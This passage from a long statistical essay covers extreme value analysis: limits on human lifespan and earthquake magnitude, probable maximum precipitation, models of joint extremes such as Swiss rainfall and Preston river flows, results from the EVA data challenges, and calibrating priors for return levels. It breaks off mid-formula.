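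Calment's record, which has stood since 1997, fits either view. Rootzén and Zholud calculated a 5% chance that the longest of 566 exponential lifetimes would match hers. *Modelling the age distribution of longevity leaders* (Kiss, Németh and Vető, 2024) gives a 0.0286% chance of a different event, that the world's oldest person at the time of Calment's death would be at least as old as she was. Its model has no maximum age and gives about a 50% chance that the oldest person alive on 1 January 2060 will be older than Calment was when she died. The model was fitted to a list of record holders compiled by the Gerontology Research Group. Belzile and colleagues consider that group's data unsuitable for statistical analysis because the longest lives are the most likely to come to its attention.

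### False ages and a moving plateau

Errors in recorded ages can hide a limit. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people recorded as 105 is really about 85 and has an 80% chance of surviving each year, while genuine 105-year-olds have a 50% chance. After ten years, about a tenth of the people recorded as 115 are really about 95. Mortality then seems to level off even if it is still rising with age. Checking each person's birth and early-life documents reduces this risk, and the levelling-off also appears in databases of records checked this way. But researchers have not validated all the data in the combined estimates, including those from Japan and the Netherlands.

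Patricio and Missov (2026), in *Rescheduled, not redefined*, offer another reason why studies disagree. They analysed people born from the mid-19th century to 1910 in twelve countries. In their model, everyone's risk of death keeps rising, but frailer people die earlier, so the survivors are increasingly robust and the group's death rate can level off. The age at which this plateau begins rose by about three months with each birth year, and is above 108 for the most recent cohorts.

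A threshold that suited people born in 1890 may thus be too low for those born in 1910, and pooling them could produce a false endpoint. Patricio and Missov do not estimate a maximum lifespan, and they caution that most countries have fewer than ten deaths per birth year at each age above about 108. The ages in their data were not individually validated, so their work does not settle the argument about age errors. For some recent cohorts, they estimate that yearly survival on the plateau is closer to one in three than one in two, so the one-in-two figure is also uncertain. At one in three, the chance of living from 110 to 130 would be 1 in 3.5 billion.

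### The largest possible earthquake

An upper limit can be impossible to determine from data even when the formula for the distribution is known. Earthquakes are an example. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, they become about ten times rarer with each unit increase in magnitude. Seismologists often assume that the law holds up to a maximum magnitude M for the region. In 2011, Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl examined whether M can be determined from a catalogue of past earthquakes.

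Suppose that a catalogue contains 1,000 earthquakes above magnitude 4. If the maximum is M, the probability that none of them exceeds magnitude m is

{ [1 − 10^(−(m − 4))] / [1 − 10^(−(M − 4))] }^1000

To find a 95% upper limit for M, the analyst sets m to the largest magnitude observed and rules out every M for which this probability is below 5%. If the largest was 6.4, the upper limit is 7.0. If it was 6.5, the limit rises to about 7.8. If it was 7.0, the probability is 37% even when M is infinite, so the analyst can't rule out any larger M.

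The catalogue therefore gives a finite upper limit only if its largest earthquake was surprisingly small. Holschneider and his co-authors showed that a confidence interval for M has some chance of being infinite, whatever the confidence level. A Bayesian analysis that treats all values of M as equally likely beforehand also fails, because the likelihood approaches a positive constant as M grows, which makes the area under the curve infinite. The analyst has to impose a highest possible M, and the answer then depends on that choice. Information about M has to come from elsewhere, such as the length and depth of the faults that could break.

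### Probable maximum precipitation

Engineers have long designed dams whose failure would endanger many people for the "probable maximum precipitation", which the traditional definition describes as the greatest rainfall physically possible at a place for a given duration. The usual method doesn't fit a tail:

1. Collect the largest storms on record in the region.
2. Scale up each storm's rainfall to the most moisture the air could plausibly hold there. A storm that dropped 300 mm from air containing 50 mm of water becomes one of 420 mm if the maximum is 70 mm.
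3. Move the storms to the dam's catchment on paper, adjusting for terrain and climate.
4. Take the highest resulting rainfall for each duration and area.

This adds physical knowledge to the record, but the result is not a true maximum, because the method assumes that one of the recorded storms turned moisture into rain as efficiently as any storm could. A more efficient storm would exceed the estimate, and a longer record would be more likely to contain one.

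In 2024 the US National Academies recommended dropping the idea of an upper bound. Their report, *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation*, redefines probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rainfall with an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded in a specified climate. This definition better reflects what is known, but estimating that depth again requires extrapolating the tail. Estimates of the shape parameter for rainfall from gauges and from simulations differ even in sign.

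### What would settle the question, and when it matters

Observations can refute a particular limit much more easily than establish one. A single validated death at 131 would rule out a maximum of 130, but some higher maximum would always remain possible. To support a limit, the shape estimate would have to be clearly negative and stay the same as the threshold rises through the ages where mortality seems to level off. With a scale of 1.5 years at 110, a limit of 135 corresponds to a shape of −0.06. An estimate of that size would exclude zero only with about 940 deaths above 110, and a limit of 160 would require about 4,000. Truncation and age errors would increase both numbers. A known biological mechanism that prevented survival past some age would be stronger evidence than either estimate.

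Whether a limit exists makes little difference to many decisions. With that scale, a pension provider would expect a 110-year-old to live another 1.50 years if there is no limit and 1.42 years if the limit is 135, a difference of one month. The limit has a larger effect on the chance of reaching 120, which is 1 in 790 without it and 1 in 5,000 with it. That difference matters more to someone insuring against a new record than to a pension fund.

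An upper limit matters more where a single extreme event could be disastrous. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, raising the maximum magnitude from 8 to 9 makes earthquakes above 7.5 about 40% more frequent, but it also makes earthquakes above 8 possible. This might require little change to an ordinary building but a different design for a nuclear plant. If rainfall had a true maximum, a dam's owner could build a spillway large enough to rule out overtopping by rain. If the design rainfall only has a very low probability of being exceeded, the people downstream still need an evacuation plan.

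## Whether extremes in different places or quantities occur together

A dam has to hold back the rain from a whole catchment, and an insurer has to pay for every house that a windstorm damages. Dam designers and insurers therefore need the probability that several quantities will be extreme in the same event. Fitting a tail to the record at each site separately does not give this probability. If two sites each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of flooding in a year, the chance that both flood in the same year could be anything from zero to 1 in 10,000.

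### Why a few parameters are not enough

For a single variable, the limit theorem leaves only the GEV, with its three parameters. To study several variables together, statisticians first convert each one to the same distribution, so that only the dependence between them is left to describe. A copula is the joint distribution that remains after such a conversion, usually to a scale from 0 to 1. For maxima it is convenient to use the scale on which P(Z ≤ z) = exp(−1/z). If the rescaled maxima of many independent pairs have a joint limit, it is then

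P(Z₁ ≤ z₁, Z₂ ≤ z₂) = exp{ −V(z₁, z₂) }

The function V must give the right distribution for each variable alone, and V(tz₁, tz₂) must equal V(z₁, z₂)/t, which is max-stability for a pair. Davison and colleagues note that V can otherwise take any form. Each extreme event can be thought of as dividing its strength between the two places in some proportion. The theory fixes the average proportion but not how the proportions vary from event to event, and no finite set of parameters covers all the possibilities. The analyst therefore has to choose a family of joint tails, as well as deciding where each tail begins.

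The calculations also become much harder with more sites. For ten sites, evaluating the likelihood once can involve more than 100,000 terms. Davison and colleagues therefore fitted many of their models to pairs of sites and added up the results.

### Two kinds of dependence

Suppose each of two variables has probability p of exceeding its own high threshold. Given that one exceeds its threshold, the probability that the other does too usually changes as p shrinks. The variables are asymptotically dependent if this conditional probability approaches a positive number as p approaches zero, and asymptotically independent if it approaches zero.

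The extremal coefficient θ summarises the dependence in the limiting distribution. For D variables on the common scale,

P(all D variables ≤ z) = exp(−θ/z)

so θ acts as an effective number of independent variables. It runs from 1, when all of them always move together, to D, when they are independent. For a pair, the probability that both stay below the level is (1 − p)^θ. The probability that both exceed it is therefore 1 − 2(1 − p) + (1 − p)^θ. For small p this is close to (2 − θ)p, and dividing by p gives a limiting conditional probability of 2 − θ.

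Davison contrasts a Gaussian pair (correlation 0.9) with an extreme-value pair (θ = 1.23). The table gives the conditional probability for each.

| Probability of exceeding the level | Gaussian pair | Extreme-value pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.77 |

At moderate levels the pairs look much the same. In 50 years of yearly maxima, the first gauge would pass its 1-in-10 level five times on average. In those years, the second gauge would also pass its own 1-in-10 level an average of 3.4 times under the Gaussian model and 3.9 times under the extreme-value model, a difference too small to detect.

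The Gaussian probability approaches zero very slowly. For an asymptotically independent pair, the probability that both variables exceed a level that each exceeds with probability p falls roughly like p^(1/η), where η measures the remaining dependence. If the variables are independent, η is 1/2 and the joint probability is p². For a Gaussian pair, η is (1 + correlation)/2, which is 0.95 here, so the joint probability falls only slightly faster than p.

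For two 1-in-10,000 events, the models give these yearly probabilities:

| Model | Both occur | At least one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value pair, θ = 1.23 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Gaussian pair, correlation 0.9 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 6,100 |
| Full independence | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |

Assuming independence is by far the worst mistake here when estimating the probability that both events occur. These variables are so closely tied that choosing the wrong kind of dependence changes the answer by a factor of only about two. The choice matters more at a correlation of 0.5, where the Gaussian probability of both events is about 1 in 430,000. An extreme-value pair with the same conditional probability at the 1-in-2 level (θ = 1.58) gives 1 in 24,000, which is 18 times as high.

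Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used the Gaussian copula to price bundles of loans, and Davison's slides repeat its later nickname, "the formula that killed Wall Street". Lenders fear many defaults at once, so underestimating dependence is dangerous for them. A polder behind two exposed stretches of dike floods if either stretch fails, and the last column shows that stronger dependence makes this less likely. Overstating dependence is therefore not always cautious, since here it would underestimate the risk of flooding.

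### Rainfall on the Swiss Plateau

Davison and colleagues compared three kinds of model using the highest daily rainfall recorded each summer from 1962 to 2008 at 51 stations between the Alps and the Jura. The stations were between 3 and 85 km apart. The researchers held back data from 16 stations to check the fitted models.

In the latent-variable model, the GEV parameters vary randomly but smoothly across the map, and the maxima at different stations are independent given those parameters. The model produced the most convincing maps of the 25-year return level, because its parameters could follow local differences in climate. But its simulated summers unrealistically put heavy rain at one point and little next to it. For groups of stations not used to fit it, the model systematically overestimated the highest rainfall in the group, because independent stations give the group more separate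 chances of a very high value. It also made the average rainfall within 10 km of Zurich vary far too little from summer to summer. Using it for a whole catchment would therefore underestimate the chance of extreme rain everywhere at once.

The copula models link the stations directly. A Gaussian copula implies θ = 2 at every distance, far above the estimates from the rainfall. That comparison is too harsh on the Gaussian copula, because 47 summers of data show dependence only at moderate levels, where a Gaussian pair can resemble an extreme-value one. The held-back stations provide better evidence. A copula based on the Student t distribution did better there than the latent-variable model, but it still had too little dependence, so the lowest values it predicted for groups of stations were too low and the highest were too high. The extremal t copula, which obeys max-stability, fitted best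 of all the models by the researchers' main criterion.

A max-stable process extends the extreme-value copula from a list of stations to every point on the map. One can build it by imagining infinitely many storms of random strength and pattern and taking the highest value at each point. The Smith model gives every storm the same smooth bell shape, and it fitted by far the worst. The Schlather model uses rougher patterns, but its θ cannot exceed 1.838, so even two places at opposite ends of a continent would have at least a 16% chance of sharing an extreme. The Brown–Resnick model, which lets dependence fade to zero with distance, matched the held-back stations well, both in pairs and in larger groups.

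In the best max-stable models, θ is 1.3 for stations about 6 km apart and 1.7 for stations about 85 km apart. The probability that two stations both reach their 100-year rainfall in the same summer would be 1 in 140 at the shorter distance and 1 in 330 at the longer one. If the stations were independent, as the latent-variable model assumes once the parameters are known, the probability would be 1 in 10,000.

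The max-stable models described the GEV parameters by simple trends in latitude and longitude, which made the maps of return levels unrealistically smooth. The model that was best for single places was the worst for joint risk, which Davison and colleagues call an awkward trade-off.

### Does dependence weaken further out?

A max-stable model has the same dependence between sites for yearly, 50-year and 1,000-year maxima. Davison and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that real dependence often weakens as events become rarer. Gabda, Towe and colleagues proposed a test of max-stability in a published comment, *Discussion of "Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes"* (2012). The test pools many groups of sites to check whether the highest transformed value in each group has the distribution exp(−θ/z), as max-stability implies.

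Davison and his co-authors applied the test to 630 pairs of Swiss stations and to hundreds of larger groups. In their *Rejoinder to "Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes"*, they report "a surprisingly good fit" but caution that the test had much less power on 47 summers of data than in the simulations of Gabda and colleagues, which had 1,000 replications. In other rainfall data, max-stability seemed appropriate for Alpine stations a few hundred metres apart, but South African stations at longer distances were nearly independent.

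The strongest criticism came later, from statisticians who had helped make these models popular. Huser, Opitz and Wadsworth (2024), in *Modeling of spatial extremes in environmental data science*, urge researchers to stop using max-stable processes as a default. One of their objections is that a map of yearly maxima usually doesn't show any real event. The highest rainfall at one station may come from a storm in June and at the next from a storm in August, so the model describes a combination of rainfall amounts that never occurred together.

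Their other main objection is that max-stable models can extrapolate poorly. If dependence weakens as events become rarer, a max-stable model fitted to the data reflects only the average strength of dependence. It then slightly underestimates the probability of joint extremes at low levels and may grossly overestimate it far beyond the data. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate for two 1-in-10,000 events occurring together was 18-fold.

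Huser and colleagues support this with four datasets: sea temperatures at 144 points in the Gulf of Aqaba, summer temperatures at 178 points in Ireland, and rainfall and wind at seven places in southern France. In each, the probability that all the sites exceeded a level, given that one did, fell as the level rose. They say this is almost always so in their experience. Four datasets can't establish how common it is, but they show that nobody should assume constant dependence without checking.

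The Swiss result may be compatible with theirs, because the region was small and fairly flat. Campbell, Grolmusova and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Extreme Rainfall via a Geometric Framework*, observe that asymptotic dependence is less common in environmental data and typically appears in small, uniform areas. So a model that works for a small area may be badly wrong for a whole country.

### Models that can produce either kind

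Newer models do not require the analyst to choose the kind of dependence in advance. Huser and Wadsworth proposed one in 2019 in which the value at place s is

X(s) = R^δ · W(s)^(1−δ)

R is a single random factor shared by every place, while W(s) varies from place to place and is asymptotically independent. Both have the same heavy tail before they are raised to their powers. If δ is above 1/2, the shared factor has the heavier tail, so the largest values occur everywhere together, when R is large. If δ is below 1/2, the largest values come from local variation, and values at two different places are asymptotically independent. The analyst estimates δ along with the other parameters.

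*Spatial Extremes at Scale* (Lee, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) applied a variant of this model to land-surface temperatures from 1979 to 2024 at 1,209 points around the Four Corners, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet. The variant's parameter α also has a critical value of 1/2.

| Season | Estimate of α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Spring | 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
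| Autumn | 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| Summer | 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.27 |

Extreme winter warmth thus appears to occur across the region at the same time, while the most extreme summer heat is more local. A separate test rejected max-stability over the whole region, but in smaller areas it often did not reject max-stability for winter, which is consistent with the high winter estimate.

The intervals make the conclusion look more certain than it is. Lee and colleagues used the same model for the entire region, with only 46 maxima per season at each point, so the conclusion about the far tail depends on the formula for X(s) still holding there. When they used a faster "low-rank" approximation, the summer estimate rose to 0.85, crossing the critical value, with an interval too narrow to show at two decimal places. Their simulations had already shown that this approximation performs poorly, so there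 is good reason to prefer 0.25. But an analyst who used only the approximation would have reported the wrong kind of dependence with great confidence.

### What data could tell them apart

Shi, Zhang and Shaby (2026), in *Log-Laplace Nuggets for Fully Bayesian Fitting of Spatial Extremes Models*, call distinguishing the two kinds a central challenge, especially for extrapolation. The most direct evidence is how the conditional probability changes as the level rises. Estimating this trend requires many joint observations at several high levels, and daily values are much better for this than yearly maxima.

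For Davison's Gaussian pair, the conditional probability falls from 0.54 at the 1-in-100 level to 0.44 at the 1-in-1,000 level. Detecting that fall at two standard errors would take about 100 days above the higher level, or nearly 300 years of independent daily values. For a Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.5, the probability falls from 0.13 to 0.05, which would take about 120 years to detect. The kind of dependence is therefore hardest to determine for places whose values are strongly correlated. Using many pairs of stations helps, but less than it would if the pairs were independent, because neighbouring pairs record the same storms.

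A clear fall in the conditional probability is good evidence against max-stability, but it does not prove asymptotic independence, because the probability might level off at, say, 0.2 beyond the data instead of going to zero. Long climate simulations can show more of the trend, provided that the simulated storms have realistic sizes and shapes.

Another approach uses the shape of the data. The analyst converts both variables to an exponential scale and divides them by the logarithm of the number of observations, n. As n grows, the points fill a fixed shape inside a square with sides of length 1. *Geometric criteria for identifying extremal dependence and flexible modeling via additive mixtures* (Lee and Wadsworth, 2025) shows that, under a further condition, a shape with a point in the top corner implies asymptotic dependence. A blunt shape implies asymptotic independence, but a shape that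 is not blunt could mean either. For the Gaussian pair with correlation 0.9, the shape reaches 95% of the way to the corner. With 10,000 observations, the largest value of each variable varies from sample to sample by about 14% of the square's side, which can easily hide the 5% gap.

Some decisions do not depend on whether extremes are asymptotically dependent. Grolmusova, Wadsworth and Thorarinsdottir (2026), in *Flood risk estimation via geometric extremal graphical models*, applied this geometric approach to 43 years of river flows at ten gauges around Preston, in north-west England. They estimated the probability that the rivers would overflow at four of the gauges in the same event, although no flow on record had reached that level at any of the four. One version of their model ruled out asymptotic dependence between neighbouring gauges on the same river. Another allowed it for three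 pairs, through a parameter whose critical value is 1. The 90% intervals for that parameter were 0.83 to 1.81, 0.81 to 1.93 and 0.67 to 1.97, so it remained unclear whether any of the pairs was asymptotically dependent. The two versions still gave similar yearly probabilities for the joint flood, 1.8 in 10,000 and 1.6 in 10,000 respectively.

The two versions agree partly because one of the four gauges has a much higher overflow level than the others, relative to its usual flows. Overflow there is more than 25 times as rare as at any other gauge, so most of the joint flood's rarity comes from that gauge's own tail. The fitted tail gives overflow at that gauge a yearly probability of about 1.4 in 10,000. A flood at all four gauges can't be more likely than a flood at one of them, so both joint estimates are slightly too high, although their intervals extend down to 0.8 in 10,000. Grolmusova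 and colleagues resampled flows that they had already converted to the common scale, so those intervals seem to leave out the uncertainty about each gauge's tail. For this flood, a better estimate of the shape parameter at the gauge where overflow is rarest would probably improve the joint estimate more than knowing which kind of dependence the river has.

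## Whether stated uncertainties hold up when tested

An analyst who gives a 95% interval for a 10,000-year water level will never find out whether it contains the true level. Statisticians can still test the method behind the interval on data for which they know the right answer, either because they simulated the data from a known formula or because they have a far longer record than the one the method uses. Real disasters also test the method, but the results are harder to interpret because nobody knows a disaster's true probability.

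### Seven teams and an invented country

Specialists in extreme values compete in a data challenge before their regular conference, EVA. For the 2023 challenge, the organisers invented a country called Utopia and gave seven teams 70 years of daily values of an environmental variable at its capital. A Utopian year has 300 days, so the teams had 21,000 observations. The variable depended on conditions such as wind speed, and the teams had to work out which conditions mattered. For each of 100 combinations of conditions, they estimated the 0.9999 quantile, the level the variable exceeds on one such day in 10,000, and gave a 50% interval for it.

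About half of each team's intervals should therefore have contained the true value. Rohrbeck, Simpson and Tawn report the actual numbers in *EVA (2023) Conference Data Challenge*.

| Team | Intervals containing the true value, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Wee Extremes | 64 |
| SHSmultiscale | 41 |
| Yahabe | 36 |
| Yalla | 36 |
| genEVA | 30 |
| Lancopula Utopiversity | 6 |
| Uniofbathtopia | 3 |

Six of the seven teams were overconfident. If a team's estimates were right on average and its errors were roughly normally distributed, 36% coverage would mean that its intervals were about 70% as wide as they should have been. A 95% interval too narrow by the same factor would contain the truth about 83% of the time.

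All the teams started from a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD), so the differences in their results came from how they used it. The organisers attribute the two lowest scores to biased estimates. Uniofbathtopia, for example, had pooled days with similar conditions, which left too little variation between its estimates. The organisers also noticed that intervals were narrower when a team calculated them from artificial data generated by its fitted model than when it resampled the observations. They warn that the first approach is safe only if the fitted model is very close to the truth.

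For example, the team Lancopula Utopiversity reports in *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia* (André, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) that the coverage of its intervals rose from 6% to 14% after it corrected a coding error. In the organisers' formula, the scale of the tail depended on wind speed and two unnamed variables. The team's model included wind speed, season and only one of those two variables. The intervals relied on artificial data from that model, which could not reveal the missing variable, so they left out an error that probably mattered a great deal.

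The contest is weaker evidence than 100 independent intervals would be, because each team calculated all of its intervals from the same 21,000 observations. One unlucky feature of the data could have made many of them wrong at once. The organisers also deliberately made the process behind the data complicated. But real weather is complicated too, and nobody can tell its analysts which variable is missing.

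The teams also estimated the 200-year level, whose true value was 196.6. All seven final estimates were too high. This was partly sensible, because beyond a 1% tolerance the scoring penalised an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the best answer was roughly the value that the analyst was 90% sure exceeded the truth. But that is no reason for a 95% interval to miss the true level, and the one André and colleagues gave with their corrected estimate of 213.1 ran from 209.3 to 242.1, entirely above it. This extrapolation, from 70 years to 200, was also far shorter than building a dike requires.

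### Fifty runs of a climate model

The 2025 contest used simulated weather instead of an invented formula. The organisers had 50 runs of a climate model, each with 165 years of daily rainfall at 25 neighbouring places. They gave the teams four runs and asked them to estimate the average number of times each of three rare events would occur per run. Two of the events never happened in the four runs, and the third happened once.

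The first event was rainfall above a certain level at all 25 places on the same day. It occurred 0.24 times per run on average, or 12 times in 8,250 simulated years. Its return period was therefore about 690 years, only slightly longer than the 660 years of data the teams had.

The teams reduced the problem to a single series and extrapolated its tail. Healy, Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues (2026), in *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles*, fitted a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the lowest of the 25 rainfall values each day. Boulin and Haufs (2025), in *Extrapolating into the Extremes with Minimum Distance Estimation*, chose the GPD whose curve lay closest to the observed frequencies. Yadav and Hazra (2026), in *Regression modeling of multivariate precipitation extremes under regular variation*, counted exceedances at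 many moderate levels, then fitted a straight line through the logarithms and extended it.

| Source | First event: estimate per run | 95% interval | Second event: estimate per run | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.15 to 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Boulin and Haufs | 0.13 | 0.019 to 0.238 | 0.44 | 0.21 to 0.67 |
| Yadav and Hazra | 0.33 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.75 |

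For the first event, two of the three intervals contain 0.24, and the other misses it by 0.002. That miss is negligible given the sampling error. A count of 12 has a standard error of about 3.5, so the climate model's underlying rate could easily be 0.17 or 0.31. The interval from 0.03 to 0.98 contains 0.24, but it is so wide that it ranked seventh among the intervals. The standard score for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses, and lower scores are better. The interval that narrowly misses scores 0.31, and the very wide one scores 0.95.

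The second event required at least six places to exceed a higher level. The interval from Healy and colleagues does not overlap with either of the others, so at least one team's 95% interval must miss the true value. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate was drastically too low. They kept the shape parameter constant through the year, although they had let it vary by month for the first event. Letting it vary for the second event would have raised their estimate from 0.07 to above 0.6, a value they considered unrealistic. This one ordinary modelling decision changed the answer more than eightfold, while their interval allowed for a factor of less than three. Their interval for the third event was also too low.

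The winners, de Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2025), used the simplest tail in *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing*. They fixed the shape at zero, so the threshold was the main choice left. For the first event, they estimated 0.12 from the highest 0.1% of days. The highest 0.5% would have given 0.26, and the highest 10% 0.22.

De Vilmarest and Wintenberger had designed a test to choose the threshold. It takes the few largest observations in increasing order and compares each with a value simulated from the model. Before each comparison, an imaginary gambler uses the earlier errors to bet on whether the simulated value will be too high or too low. If the model is right, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings suggest that the simulated values are consistently too high or consistently too low. For the first event, the test favoured the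 two lower thresholds. They chose the higher one instead because a plot of the fit looked better there, and later called this "a bad choice".

The gambler's success is not strong evidence for the test. The test used only the three largest observations, and de Vilmarest and Wintenberger concede that so few rounds can detect only large errors, with little confidence. With five observations instead of three, the scores indicated a different threshold.

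### Estimated levels are exceeded too often

A builder may care less about coverage than about whether floods exceed the estimated level as often as the stated probability implies. If they do, the method is reliable, or calibrated. In *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) tested maximum likelihood in this way:

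1. Choose a true GEV and generate 50 yearly maxima from it.
2. Fit a GEV to those maxima by maximum likelihood and calculate its T-year level.
3. Use the true distribution to calculate the real probability of exceeding that level.
4. Average this probability over 5,000 such samples.

They did the same for the normal distribution and several others. The GEV in the table has a shape of −0.25.

| Stated return period | Actual return period, GEV | Actual return period, normal |
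|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 36 years | 40 years |
| 100 years | 59 years | 74 years |
| 150 years | 76 years | 106 years |
| 200 years | 89 years | 135 years |

The fitted family was correct in every case, so model uncertainty did not affect the results. If a government built 1,000 flood defences to the 100-year level, estimating each level from a 50-year record like those in the simulation, it would expect 10 of them to overflow in an average year, but about 17 would.

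The error comes from treating the estimated parameters as if they were the true ones. An exponential tail shows how this works. Suppose that n excesses over a threshold have an average of x̄ and that their true mean is μ. The maximum likelihood estimate of the level that one excess in T passes is x̄ · log T, and the true probability of passing it is exp(−x̄ · log T/μ). Take T = 200. If x̄ is 20% too high, one excess in 577 passes the estimated level. If x̄ is 20% too low, one in 69 does. The two errors are equally large, but the average of the two probabilities is 1 in 124 instead of 1 in 200. Averaging over all possible samples gives

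(1 + log(T)/n)^(−n)

This is always larger than 1/T, and the gap grows with T and shrinks with n.

| Number of excesses | Actual probability when the stated one is 1 in 200 | Actual probability when the stated one is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 in 122 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 50 | 1 in 154 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 100 | 1 in 175 | 1 in 6,700 |

The errors are larger for the GEV than for the exponential tail because the GEV's shape is uncertain too, while the exponential tail has only one parameter to estimate. Jewson and colleagues also tested the GEV with samples of 25 and 100 and found that the error shrinks as the sample grows.

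### Averaging over the parameters

The remedy is the predictive distribution, the average over parameter values that raised the invented tide gauge's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,000. If f(y; θ) is the density of a new observation when the parameters are θ, the predictive density is

p(y | data) = ∫ f(y; θ) · p(θ | data) dθ

where p(θ | data) is the posterior distribution, which combines the likelihood with a prior.

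For the exponential tail, with a prior proportional to 1/μ, the integral has a simple solution:

P(new excess > y | data) = [1 + y/(n · x̄)]^(−n)

This distribution is a GPD with scale x̄ and shape 1/n. Uncertainty about the mean makes the exponential tail slightly heavy. One excess in T should now pass n · x̄ · (T^(1/n) − 1). With 50 excesses and T = 10,000, that level is 10.1 times the average excess, compared with 9.2 times under maximum likelihood.

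The new level is exactly reliable. For any number c, the average of exp(−c · n · x̄/μ) over all possible samples is (1 + c)^(−n). When c is T^(1/n) − 1, this average equals 1/T, whatever the true mean.

Jewson and colleagues call a prior chosen to produce this agreement a calibrating prior. Unlike a prior based on other gauges, it doesn't express any knowledge about the river or the climate. For families such as the normal and the Gumbel, where shifting and stretching one member can produce any other, a prior proportional to 1 divided by the scale removes the error completely. No prior removes it completely for the GEV and GPD when the shape is unknown, because shifting and stretching a distribution never changes its shape.

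They therefore tried several priors for the GEV and GPD. The best one treated all shapes as equally likely and kept the usual prior for the scale. Its predictions were almost perfectly reliable with 100 observations and still much better than those from maximum likelihood with 50, but they were less accurate with 25. For samples of 25 from a GEV with a shape of −0.25, predictions based on a normal distribution were more reliable than those based on the GEV itself. With so few data, the error added by estimating a third parameter can outweigh the benefit of using the correct family.

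This result covers return periods of up to 200 years and applies only when the fitted family is right, or nearly so. It is also an average over many records, which helps a government with 1,000 defences because levels that are too high in some places offset levels that are too low in others, but a town with a single dike may still have a level that is too low.

### Venezuela, December 1999

Rainfall at Maiquetía shows how much the averaging can matter. When Davison added December 1999 to his data, the estimated yearly probability of 410 mm of rain in a day rose from 1 in 9,400 to about 1 in 260.

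That one observation raised the estimated shape by less than one and a half of its original standard errors, so the stated uncertainty about the shape was reasonable. Averaging the probability of 410 mm over a normal distribution for the shape, with the location and scale fixed at his estimates from the earlier data, gives about 1 in 1,000, which an analyst could have calculated in 1998. Three quarters of that probability comes from shapes above 0.30, which had only about a 16% chance under the 1998 analysis.

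The storm would still have been a surprise at a probability of 1 in 1,000, but a planner responsible for many towns below steep slopes should treat that probability very differently from 1 in 9,400. The averaging helps much less if the analyst has already fixed the shape parameter at zero, because it then covers only the uncertainty in the location and scale. It also cannot make up for a rare type of storm missing from the record.

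### The Pacific Northwest, June 2021

Models fitted to temperature records usually have a negative shape parameter, and therefore an upper limit. In June 2021, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of North America exceeded the limits of models fitted to earlier data, so those models had given the event a probability of zero.

Kelowna's 44.6 °C, more than 5 °C above any other yearly maximum in its series, shows how easily this can happen. If yearly maxima there had a shape of −0.2 and a scale of 1.66 °C, their upper limit would be only 4 °C above the level expected once in the 37 years before the heatwave.

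When analysts add the event to the data, the fitted limit must rise above it, and the event's estimated probability changes from zero to a positive number. In a rapid study of the heatwave, Philip and colleagues estimated that such an event would occur roughly once in 1,000 years in the climate of the time. Jewson and colleagues list that study among several that used maximum likelihood to estimate the parameters.

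The estimated upper limit is so uncertain that a probability of zero for events beyond it never deserved much trust. A predictive distribution that gives some weight to every value of the shape parameter has no upper limit, so it would have given the heatwave a small probability instead of zero. That probability depends heavily on the prior for shape values that the data make unlikely. We can't tell from one extraordinary event whether the earlier models had merely underestimated the limit or had missed a combination of weather conditions absent from the record.

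### Putting a trend into the model

The climate had also warmed during those records, so the yearly maxima did not all come from one distribution. The usual solution is to let the location of the GEV depend on the global mean temperature r:

η = a + b · r

The analyst estimates a and b together with the scale and shape, then calculates return levels for the climate of a chosen year. Jewson and colleagues did this with 122 yearly maximum temperatures from De Bilt in the Netherlands. They estimated that the location rises by 3.13 °C for each degree of global warming, and that the scale is 1.66 °C and the shape is −0.32.

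The maximum likelihood estimate of the return period for the 29.7 °C reached at De Bilt in the 2018 heatwave is 90 years in the climate of 2022. Those figures imply an upper limit of about 30.9 °C for 2022, only 1.2 °C above the 2018 temperature. An analyst who took that limit literally would risk the same surprise as in 2021.

Jewson and colleagues also compared the GEV with other distributions, using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The normal distribution received 34% of the weight, the GEV 25%, the logistic 22% and the Gumbel almost none. A GEV whose scale also changed with the warming received 16%, and one whose scale and shape both changed received 2.5%. With calibrating priors, the normal distribution gave the heatwave a return period of 44 years. The GEV and logistic gave 34 and 52 years, but the paper is inconsistent about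 which figure belongs to which distribution. Its conclusions give 52 years for the GEV.

All three are much shorter than 90 years, so accounting for parameter uncertainty mattered more here than the choice among these models. The choice would matter more at longer return periods, because the normal and logistic distributions have no upper limit. The Akaike weights don't show which model extrapolates best, because they depend on how well each model describes the whole record.

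A trend also makes the estimates less certain. For the normal distribution, the predictive return level is the estimated centre plus a multiple of the estimated standard deviation. Apart from a small change in the multiple itself, adding a trend changes the factor in front from √(1 + 1/n) to

√(1 + 1/n + R₀/R)

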